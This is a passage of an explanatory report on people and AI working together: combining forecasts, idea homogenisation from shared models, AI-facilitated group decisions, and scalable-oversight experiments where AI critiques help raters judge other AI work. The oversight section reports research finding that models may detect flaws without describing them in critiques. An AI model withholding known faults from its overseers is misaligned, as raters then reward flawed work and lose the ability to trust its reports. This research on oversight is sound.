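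Such a trial would need about 350 independent opportunities to find an issue in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of issues found. In practice it would need more, because a lawyer who finds one issue is more likely to find others. The Los Angeles trial had 89 defects per arm, so the eight extra defects that students caught with the assistant could be due to chance.

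## Forecasters using AI

A forecast reduces everything the forecaster considered to one number. Someone estimating the chance that a parliament will pass a bill by December might weigh the size of the majority, the sitting days left and how often similar bills run late, and then write "43%". If working with an AI leads this person to overlook one of those factors, a researcher can't tell from the number. The omission shows up only as lower accuracy or, if many people overlook the same factor, as forecasts that are too similar.

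Compression also makes two forecasts hard to combine, because the numbers alone don't show whether they rest on the same evidence. This is how radiologists came to double-count an AI's estimate. Averaging can instead undercount separate evidence. In an invented example, 20% of such bills pass on time, and the person and the AI each know a different fact that triples those odds. Each forecasts 43%, so their average is also 43%, but the two facts together should raise the forecast to 69%.

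### How much weight the person deserves

With enough past forecasts, a team can work out how to weight the person and the AI without knowing their reasons. Suppose neither forecasts too high or too low on average. Let s_H and s_A be the standard deviations of the person's and the AI's errors, and r the correlation between those errors. If the combined forecast gives the person weight w and the AI weight 1 − w, the variance of its error is

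w²s_H² + (1 − w)²s_A² + 2w(1 − w) r s_H s_A

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this variance smallest:

w* = (s_A² − r s_H s_A) / (s_H² + s_A² − 2r s_H s_A)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts, so it is positive unless they always differ by the same amount. The sign of w* therefore depends on the numerator, and the person deserves a positive weight only if

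r < s_A / s_H

A person who is more accurate than the AI always meets this condition, because the ratio is then above 1. A less accurate person meets it only if their errors differ enough from the AI's. In the case below, s_H is 0.30, s_A is 0.20 and r is 0.3.

| Weight on the person | Spread of the combined forecast's errors |
|---|---|
| 0 (AI alone) | 0.200 |
| 0.23 (best weight) | 0.187 |
| 0.50 (simple average) | 0.204 |
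| 1 (person alone) | 0.300 |

The person's errors are 50% larger than the AI's, but including the person's forecast still improves on the AI alone if its weight is below about 0.47. The best weight is half that limit. A simple average gives the person's forecast a weight of 0.5, which makes the result slightly worse than the AI alone.

The person's forecast stops being useful when r reaches 0.67. Above that, the best weight for it is negative, so the combined forecast should move away from the person's. This happens when the person's forecast is little more than the AI's with extra error added. Someone who sees the AI's forecast before making their own may pass 0.67 without noticing, because their errors will start to resemble the AI's.

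AI systems working together also do better when they make different errors. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), forecasts improved when three different models reviewed each other's work, but not when the reviewers were copies of one model.

### Why no fixed rule is safe

A team with no track record can't estimate r, so it might use a rule of thumb, such as averaging or trusting whichever party is more confident. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) studied rules that turn the two parties' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. They assumed that each party is calibrated, so events to which it gives a 75% chance happen 75% of the time. They proved that any such rule will be less accurate than both parties on some sets of questions, unless it essentially always follows the same party.

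The invented set of 18 questions below follows the method of their proof.

| Number of questions | Person's forecast | AI's forecast | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 75% | No |
| 1 | 33% | 100% | Yes |
| 6 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| 2 | 75% | 33% | No |
| 1 | 100% | 33% | Yes |
| 6 | 75% | 100% | Yes |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, the person says 75% on eight questions, and the event happens in six of them. If each party answers "yes" whenever their forecast is above 50%, each is right on 15 of the 18 questions. Averaging the forecasts gets only 14 right, because 33% and 75% average to 54%, and none of the four events with that pair of forecasts happened. Trusting the more confident party also gets 14 right, because 75% is further from 50% than 33% is.

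Calibration describes how often each party is right overall, but not how often it is right when the other disagrees. The AI's 75% forecasts come true three quarters of the time, but never when the person says 33%. Changing the rule to answer "no" when the person says 33% and the AI says 75% would fix these questions but fail on others, because a set can be constructed in which both parties are calibrated and the event always happens when they give those forecasts.

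Peng and colleagues allow one exception. A calibrated party that gives a probability of exactly 0 or 100% is always right, so the other can safely defer to it. They suggest letting one party make the decisions and the other override only obvious mistakes, as automated systems do with line calls in tennis. A forecast of 95% isn't enough, because it may be far less reliable when the other party disagrees. The exception rarely applies in practice, since people who say they are certain are sometimes wrong.

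The theorem matters less to forecasters than to a court that has to detain or release someone. Forecasters usually use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Peng and colleagues note that simple averaging never does worse than the less accurate party on squared error. On the 18 questions, averaging does better than either party alone, with a Brier score of 0.088 compared with 0.120 for each. The four wrong answers came from forecasts of 54%, just on the wrong side of 50%. A yes-or-no test counts them as full errors, but their Brier scores are only slightly worse than that of a 50% forecast.

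Combining a person's and an AI's forecasts can also work reliably if their errors are independent, or if somebody has learned from past results when each tends to be right. Their errors are rarely independent, so it is more realistic to use a record of their past forecasts on the same questions.

### A good assistant and a deliberately poor one

These results concern forecasts combined by a formula. A forecaster who chats with an AI usually combines its forecast with their own without one. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested this with 991 people recruited online. In November 2023, participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, including a stock index, the number of migrants arriving in Europe by sea and the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide.

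Some participants had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to act as a "superforecaster", someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Others had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar events have happened before). A control group had a much weaker model that was told not to forecast. Everyone had to send the assistant at least one message. The table gives errors in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question.

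| Error (lower is better) | Weak model, no forecasts | Superforecaster assistant | Deliberately poor assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Crowd median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Crowd median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The good and poor GPT-4 assistants both reduced individual forecasters' errors by about a quarter, with no significant difference between them. This result depends heavily on one question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power. Many participants seem to have entered something closer to Bitcoin's price in dollars, a mistake less common among users of the poor assistant. Without this question, the good assistant reduced errors by about 40% and the poor one by 29%. The researchers decided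 to remove the question only after seeing the data, so these figures are less reliable than the original ones.

Surprisingly, even the poor assistant helped. When the researchers asked it for forecasts directly, it overestimated sea arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the good assistant, and it was further from the truth on all six questions. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that it gave them a sense of scale. The poor assistant's figure for the number of flights in operation worldwide was 46% too high, but that is still very useful to someone who has no idea whether the number is a thousand or a million. On that question, its users had an average error of 0.03, compared with 0.39 in the control group.

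The experiment can't show that people and an AI forecast better together than either would alone. It had no group without an AI, so the researchers can't rule out that the assistants made people's forecasts worse overall, though they think this unlikely. They also reported the assistants' own forecasts only as percentage deviations, so readers can't compare them directly with the participants' scores.

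### When individuals improve and the crowd gets worse

The median of many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, because some people guess too high and others too low. If everyone consults the same assistant, they may all err in the same direction, and then the median will too. Schoenegger and colleagues expected this to make the crowd median less accurate, but over all six questions the median did not get worse with either assistant.

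Without the Bitcoin question, the good assistant improved the accuracy of both the individuals and the crowd, while the poor one reduced individuals' errors from 0.67 to 0.47 but raised the crowd's from 0.15 to 0.28. A company that tracked only its staff's individual accuracy would count the poor assistant as a success, even if the company relied on the median of their forecasts.

The researchers draw no firm conclusion, and the evidence doesn't support one, because only five questions remain and the paper's description of the calculation is ambiguous. The crowd figures could be either the error of the median forecast or the median of individual errors, and only the first measures how a crowd performs. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the assistant replaced people's scattered errors with a smaller, shared one.

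### How far people move toward a machine's forecast

In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020), the AI supplied only a number. Volunteers in an eight-month tournament forecast political and economic events, such as the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar. All of them saw charts of past data, and some also saw a statistical model's forecast. The researchers assumed that people in this group mixed what they would have forecast anyway, x, with the model's forecast, m:

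forecast = αx + (1 − α)m

They couldn't observe x directly, so they estimated it from forecasts by people who never saw the model. The average α was 0.86, so people gave the model only 14% of the weight. In the worked example above, where the AI was the better forecaster, a weight of 0.86 on the person would give a spread of about 0.27, barely better than the person's 0.30 when working alone.

The forecasters were not clearly wrong to give the models so little weight, because the models in this tournament were about as good as the people. In simulations, trusting the models more helped on questions where the models were good, but did more harm on questions where they were poor. The more skilled forecasters gave the models more weight overall and were better at recognising when a model would help.

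People, especially the less skilled forecasters, also moved further toward the model when it supported what they already believed. Doing the opposite would help them notice more, because the model is more likely to reflect something they missed when it disagrees with them.

People who saw the model's forecast gave forecasts that were more alike, with an average variance of 0.052 instead of 0.073. This doesn't show that anyone overlooked anything. If everyone did the same research as before and then gave the model's forecast a weight of 14%, the variance would fall to 0.86², or 74%, of its original level. It fell to 71%. The two figures are close partly because the researchers estimated the 14% weight from the same forecasts, but the calculation shows how a group's forecasts can become more alike with no change in what its members know. Abeliuk and colleagues also cite an earlier study in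 which advice affected people's research less than it affected how they formed a judgment afterwards.

### Managers who correct the software

Companies that make and ship goods have combined human and machine forecasts for decades. Software predicts demand for each product from past sales, and a planner then adjusts the figure, supposedly to account for unusual circumstances. In principle this is close to ideal, because a planner may know about a promotion or a lost customer that doesn't appear in the sales history.

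In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found that upward adjustments to forecasts were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones. Upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, which the researchers attribute to a general bias toward optimism. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) had earlier found that planners used news likely to raise demand far less effectively than news likely to lower it.

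If planners knew things the software didn't, such as the promotion, the loss came mostly from misjudging the effect on sales rather than from failing to notice. Showing them more information would not correct that, but a record of how their past upward adjustments turned out might. However, some adjustments may have been hunches, and these figures can't distinguish those from misjudged facts.

More recent field experiments suggest that how much people contribute depends on the kind of forecast. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large retail experiment in which fully automated forecasts did best over short periods with high uncertainty, while human involvement improved accuracy over long periods in more stable conditions. It also describes a study of bakeries where AI support made next-day forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but lowered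 total sales. Sales may have fallen because bakeries with little left over at closing time have sometimes run out of bread, and measures of forecast accuracy don't count the customers who left with nothing.

### Copying, checking and exploring

A pilot study by Ming (2026), *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, compared people alone, AI alone and people using AI on the same pool of questions. The 77 participants worked in teams of three, but each entered their own forecasts on ten questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, so answering 50% every time would score 25.

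| | Participants | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who went back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |

The three groups with AI together averaged between 13 and 14, slightly better than people alone and far worse than the AI alone. Ming emphasises the nine who beat the average model and found that they scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to take another person's perspective.

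The people who "adopted" the AI's answer can't simply have copied the forecasts the models made alone, because even the weakest of the four models scored 7.1. The models may have given different answers in conversation, or people may have changed the numbers. The nine people who used the AI to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. Ming suggests that they used it to strengthen their reasoning rather than to challenge it. If so, they were like the physicians who gained confidence when an AI repeated their own diagnoses.

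Ming sorted people into these styles afterwards, using notes on how they worked, so the styles may reflect differences in ability rather than cause the differences in accuracy. The groups are small, and teammates who discussed the same questions are not independent data points. Ming also doesn't report whether participants could look up Polymarket's own odds, which scored 3.5. Anyone who copied those odds would have appeared to work very well with an AI.

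The notes on how people worked come closer to showing what was noticed than any of the scores do. In the nine successful cases, people explored what might intervene and what the market might have missed, while the model handled the parts that depended on data. This suggests that each contributed reasons the other lacked, but the description is too general to show how many reasons either would have found alone, or how many they dropped.

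### Professionals and bots in 2026

Ordinary participants are much weaker forecasters than current AI, but the best human forecasters are not. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments called FutureEval that compare AI bots with professionals chosen for their track records. Metaculus calculates a head-to-head score on each question with a fixed set of answers as

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

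where both probabilities are those given to the outcome that occurred. The bots' score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, according to Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of −20 means that where the bots gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, the professionals typically gave it 61%. At −0.26, the professionals gave it 50.1%. The summer difference is nowhere near statistical significance (p = 0.935), and that p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either side could be somewhat better.

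These scores compare a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. The median forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the median forecast of the best ten. A simple median gives weak and strong bots equal weight, so adding forecasters can make a group worse.

Other comparisons are more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI has probably caught up on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does. It cites a case where superforecasters barely reacted to news about US interest rates and were right. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, and its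 remark that Metaculus's professionals lead "by a large margin" does not describe either of the 2026 results. But its objection also bears on r, because if AI forecasts follow the market and the superforecasters' do not, the two will make different errors. A client could then gain from having both, even if they are equally accurate.

Equal accuracy is where a simple average works best. When s_H and s_A are the same, the best weight is one half whatever the correlation, and the combined spread is

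s × √((1 + r) / 2)

When the errors of two forecasts have a correlation of 0.3, averaging the forecasts reduces the spread of the errors by 19%. At a correlation of 0.9, the reduction is less than 3%. Professionals and the best bots therefore probably have something to gain from combining their forecasts, but the head-to-head scores don't show how much, because they don't measure this correlation.

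*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes research in which showing language models the median human forecast improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%. The models may not have added anything to what people already knew, since a model would also improve if it moved toward a better forecast without any reasoning of its own.

FutureEval's written explanations could help measure what professionals and bots each notice. Metaculus chooses its professionals partly for describing their reasoning clearly, and its own bots have to describe one scenario for each answer to a yes-or-no question before giving a probability. Researchers could compare the two sets of reasons, much as in the contract-review trial proposed earlier, and then see which of them professionals give when they can see a bot's analysis. The professionals can read each other's forecasts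 and comments, so their reasons would have to be treated as the team's rather than any one person's. The panel judging the reasons would have to finish before the outcome was known, because an event that fails to happen doesn't show that the reasons for expecting it were bad.

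## Many people consulting the same model

When many forecasters consult the same assistant, their errors may become more alike and stop cancelling out. Similarly, if everyone in a group asks the same model before pooling ideas or considerations, each person's list can get longer while the group's combined list gets shorter.

Suppose ten people each list six ideas. Three are obvious and appear on every list, and the other three appear on nobody else's. Together the ten people have 3 + (10 × 3) = 33 different ideas. Now suppose they all consult the same model first. It gives everyone the same six ideas, the three obvious ones and three new ones, and each person adds two that nobody else has. Every list grows from six ideas to eight, but the combined list shrinks from 33 to 6 + (10 × 2) = 26.

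Each person has gained three ideas and lost one, so each has more ideas than before. But the group gains only three ideas in total, because the model gives everyone the same three, and it loses a different idea from each person. In this example, the model helps groups of one or two and harms groups of more than three.

| People in the group | Different ideas without the model | Different ideas with the model |
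|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 33 | 26 |
| 100 | 303 | 206 |

Real people's ideas overlap more than they do in this example, so the figures for large groups are too high in both columns. The example still shows why a study of individuals could miss most of the loss. One person and the model have nine different ideas between them, so a person who lists eight has 89% of them. Ten people and the model have 36 between them, and the group's 26 are 72% of those. A committee whose members all read one model's critique before rating a piece of work could lose findings in the same way.

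### Better ideas that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for young readers. Some wrote alone, and others could request one or up to five story ideas from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to up to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and of usefulness by 9.0%. Usefulness meant that a story suited its audience and could become a publishable book. Writers who scored lowest on a separate creativity test gained the most.

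Doshi and Hauser compared the stories' content by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. On a 100-point scale, each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group was 0.9 points higher with one AI idea and 0.7 points higher with up to five. These are small changes, but similarity among the unaided stories had a range of only 8.1 points. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the AI while the range of stories narrows.

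In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed five earlier experiments on brainstorming with ChatGPT. According to Axios' *Study* (2025), they counted "unique concepts", groups of one or more ideas that don't overlap with any others in the set. In one experiment, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Only 6% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% in the human-only group, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity*. Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that nine of the ChatGPT users chose the same name for their toy, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

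The percentage of ideas that are unique can overstate the loss, because a group still has an idea when several members share it. In the invented example, the share of entries that appear on only one list falls by half, from 30 out of 60 to 20 out of 80, while the number of different ideas falls by only a fifth. Meincke and colleagues also measured similarity with embeddings and found that ideas from ChatGPT users were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. One experiment showed no clear drop in variety, possibly because the task allowed little variety to begin with.

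The toy experiment is an extreme case. *Does generative AI make us think alike* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety across users. The loss was greater when the task constrained what people could suggest. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) found in an experiment with 36 people that different users' ideas were less distinct with ChatGPT than with another creativity tool, so the loss doesn't seem to come from using just any such tool.

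### Who supplies the ideas

In the invented example, the combined list shrinks because the model's ideas displace people's own. Dong and Yakura tested whether the loss depends on when in the task the AI helps (*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, 2026). They asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a very boring class. Some wrote alone, and others first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could adopt, adapt or ignore. The rest wrote their own metaphor and then saw five suggested explanations of it.

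| Average similarity to the other metaphors (lower means more varied) | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggested explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became clearly more alike only when the AI suggested them. Independent raters considered these metaphors more apt and better explained than unaided ones, so an individual writer has a reason to use the AI this way even though it makes metaphors less varied across writers. Help with explanations also reduced variety. When Dong and Yakura compared the full answers, including the explanations, those within each AI group were more alike than those in the group without AI.

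The effect may also continue after people stop using the AI. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people who had seen AI-written strategies for finding ideas kept producing more similar ideas after the researchers withdrew the AI.

AI ideas don't always reduce variety, however. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked people for hypotheses about strange events, such as stars disappearing one by one from the night sky. When a model suggested ideas and people wrote the answers, the answers varied more than when people worked alone. In story writing, the same arrangement produced slightly less variety than working alone. The hypothesis results may differ from those of the metaphor experiment because a suggested metaphor is already a finished answer, while an idea for a hypothesis still needs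 work. Consistent with this, variety was lower when the model wrote a draft and people only edited it.

Nguyen and colleagues also worked out how variety changes as more people use the AI. They define variety as the average difference between two answers picked at random. If a share x of people use the AI, both answers come from unaided people with probability (1 − x)², both from AI users with probability x², and one from each with probability 2x(1 − x). The variety of the whole pool is therefore

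V(x) = (1 − x)²V_H + x²V_A + 2x(1 − x)D

where V_H is the variety among unaided answers, V_A the variety among AI users' answers, and D the average difference between an unaided answer and an AI user's. Variety rises at first if D is larger than V_H, meaning that AI users' answers differ more from unaided answers than unaided answers differ from one another. With invented values of 0.60 for V_H, 0.40 for V_A and 0.70 for D, variety rises from 0.60 to 0.625 when a quarter of people use the AI. It returns to 0.60 when half do, and falls to 0.40 when everyone does. A pilot with a few users could thus find that an AI adds variety even though giving it to the whole organisation would reduce it.

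The researchers saw such peaks in several of their curves. They calculated the curves by mixing answers from separate groups, so they did not observe what happens when people choose whether to use the AI.

### Consulting more models

Using many models, or having one model answer as many different people, can add variety but may not replace the variety that people provide. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, drawing on five models and a range of personas increased variety in most arrangements. Dong and Yakura created a simulated writer for each of their participants, with the same age, education, first language and other characteristics. The best of three models produced only 75% as much variety as people writing without AI.

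*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 66 models. It used lists of unusual uses for a brick from 240 people and one list of ten uses from each model. Three embedding programs converted every use into a position in a space of meanings, and clustering software then grouped similar uses, such as building things or weighing things down.

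Their measure, EDGE, gives a use a high score if it is far from any dense cluster, like breaking a brick down to make dye, or if it falls between clusters, like stacking bricks to play "extreme Jenga". The researchers standardised the scores for both properties and averaged them over each person's or model's list. People scored about 1.5 standardised units higher than the models, so their ideas lay much further outside the common clusters. In three kinds of task, including college admissions essays, people also scored 1.0 to 1.3 units higher than GPT-5-mini alone.

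In another comparison, people listed unusual uses for a fork. The 193 people who worked alone scored 0.39 units higher than the 100 who worked with GPT-4. Based on the published totals, people with GPT-4 listed an average of 10.7 uses each, and those without it listed 6.8. This resembles the invented example, with longer individual lists that stay closer to the common ideas. But the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They may also have had different instructions about how many uses to list.

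EDGE measures how unusual an idea is compared with the others, not whether it would work. A nonsensical use for a brick could also be far from every cluster, so Moon and colleagues checked whether the human answers furthest from the AI's were worse than the rest. In one task, people advised a student whose roommate was stealing food from the pizzeria where they both worked. Raters considered the more distant answers more original, but distance was almost unrelated to quality. An answer one standard deviation further from the AI's was only 0.02 standard deviations better, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.08.

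The essays that differed most from the AI's scored higher for creativity, and their writers had slightly better test scores and college grades. These results may reflect differences between the writers more than the usefulness of their ideas. Read cautiously, they suggest that the human ideas AI tends to miss are, on average, no worse than those it covers, so a group that loses them loses more than just bad ideas.

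### Facts that only one person knows

Unlike these creative tasks, the hidden profile task, which psychologists have used since the 1980s, has a complete list of the relevant facts. A group has to choose the best of several options, and each member receives only some of the facts. The researchers distribute the facts so that the best option looks worse than another until members share the facts that only they have. Groups often fail because they mostly discuss facts that everyone already has.

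In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues gave groups of five people facts about three fictional cities that might host a sporting event. If each favourable fact adds a point and each unfavourable one subtracts one, the cities score as follows.

| Facts available | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member "Blue" alone | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Member "Orange" alone | 2 | 3 | 2 |
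| Each of the other three members alone | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| All five members together | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Based on their own facts, every member would choose Myloria, but all the facts together clearly favor Eldoron. The 281 groups discussed the choice by text for ten minutes, some with GPT-4o as a facilitator. GPT-4o had no facts about the cities. Its job was to get members to share theirs and to keep track of pros and cons. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than unaided groups. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of unaided groups. Human volunteers in the same role brought out few extra facts. They addressed a particular member in 25% of their messages, compared with 68% for GPT-4o.

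The additional facts did not improve the choices. Only 23% of groups with GPT-4o chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of unaided groups, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups failed mostly in judging the facts they had. If they had added up the points for the facts they mentioned, 63% of groups with GPT-4o and 60% of groups without it would have chosen Eldoron. So at least 40% of the groups with GPT-4o mentioned enough facts to favour Eldoron, the best city, but chose another.

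A November 2026 experiment had better results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each candidate had ten attributes. All three members could see four of them, and each member could see two more that the others couldn't. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. In some groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in when it judged that this would help, by summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member or arguing against an early agreement. It had no access to the candidates' ratings. Its messages went either to one member privately or to the whole group.

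| | No AI | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of privately held facts mentioned about the best candidate, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Groups in which all three members chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (33%) | 26 of 46 (57%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |

Groups that received shared messages mentioned more private facts about the best candidate than any other groups. The difference was statistically significant compared with groups without AI, but not compared with groups that received private messages. GPT-5 had no facts of its own to add, so all of the increase came from what members already knew. An AI can therefore widen what a group considers if its job is to draw out people's knowledge, though it can narrow it by giving everyone the same ideas. The improvement was modest, since even the groups that received shared messages left out more than half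 of the private facts about the best candidate.

Better noticing can't fully explain the better choices, because private messages improved choices just as much but brought out hardly any more private facts. The researchers counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with GPT-5 were far more likely to vote unanimously. Some groups may have succeeded because the AI helped them agree on a candidate that most members already preferred.

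The task was also easier than choosing a city. Participants knew exactly how to identify the best candidate, and they didn't all start out favouring the same wrong one. A group that disagrees at the start has a reason to compare facts, while five people who all prefer Myloria may see little need to.

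## Experiments on people who oversee AI with AI help

The AI facilitators in the group experiments had no facts of their own, so they could only help people share what they already knew. In scalable oversight, the assisting AI also looks for faults in another AI's work and shows them to the rater, the person judging that work. If the rater misses a fault, the developer may end up rewarding it.

### Critiques of summaries and code

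One of the oldest oversight experiments is also one of the few that recorded lists of the flaws people found. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained an OpenAI language model to point out flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Raters wrote down every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

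The writers planted a hard-to-detect flaw in some of the summaries. They later checked whether raters had found it and whether the raters' other critiques were valid.

| Summaries with a planted flaw | No help | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Raters with help found more flaws with almost no loss of precision, but they seem to have contributed fewer findings of their own. Across all the summaries, they wrote about 50% more critiques than unaided raters. They took roughly as many from the model as unaided raters wrote in total, so their own additions came to only about half the unaided number. Some drop was inevitable, as with the code reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments. To compare the 45% with the union of what the model and unaided raters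 found, a researcher would also need to know how many planted flaws the model's critiques identified and how many of those the unaided raters missed.

A model may also detect a flaw without reporting it. Saunders and colleagues compared models' ability to detect flawed answers with their ability to describe the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two narrowed in larger models, and suggest that even large models may have relevant knowledge that their critiques leave out.

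*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it mostly on code in which contractors had deliberately inserted subtle bugs. The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. In the team condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them.

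| | Contractor alone | CriticGPT alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that missed no clear, severe problem | Fewest | More | About as many as CriticGPT alone |
| Invented bugs and trivial complaints | Fewest | Most | In between |

Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and seldom added their own, so they worked mainly as a filter. CriticGPT alone could make fewer false claims by writing shorter, more cautious reviews, but it then missed more real problems. The filtering was useful because the teams' reviews were more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own would have been at the same rate of false claims.

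The contractors therefore contributed mostly by judging. If unaided contractors would have caught some bugs that CriticGPT missed, a team that caught every bug that either would have caught alone would have been more comprehensive than CriticGPT. These teams were not, and the ratings don't show how many bugs only the contractors would have caught. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker unaided results mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

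The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When it claimed to find a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave such answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and reading a critique may make people harsher. Still, it suggests that the critiques revealed more than a second reading without them would have.

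### Right verdicts and missed flaws

The other experiments in this section score only the rater's verdict, such as whether a statement is true or an AI's behaviour is safe. A rater can reach the right verdict after missing most of the flaws. For example, a reviewer who finds only one of a program's three bugs will correctly reject the program, but the other two bugs will remain after the developer fixes the reported one. Verdict scores are therefore only indirect evidence of how much raters notice.

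### Fact-checking Gemini's answers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers tested how accurately people and an AI could check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. The AI checked each sentence 50 times, each time splitting it into claims, searching the web, selecting quotes, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. After discarding badly formatted runs, the researchers took the majority verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. The human raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and could also search the web.

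| Source of the verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several raters | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters taking the low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters also seeing the AI's search results and quotes | 91.3% |

The last two rows are examples of hybridisation, and the final one combines it with rater assistance. Raters took the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote 71.3%. The improvement over the AI alone is the share of sentences handed over multiplied by the difference in accuracy on them:

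(280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 1.6 percentage points

With the AI's search results and quotes, the majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raises the improvement to 3.5 points. Both gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

The researchers tried several kinds of help besides the quotes. They divided a pool of raters into ten groups that worked during the same period. One group had no help, and eight saw different parts of the AI's output, from search results alone to search results, quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence together. The last group saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for four of the groups.

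| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

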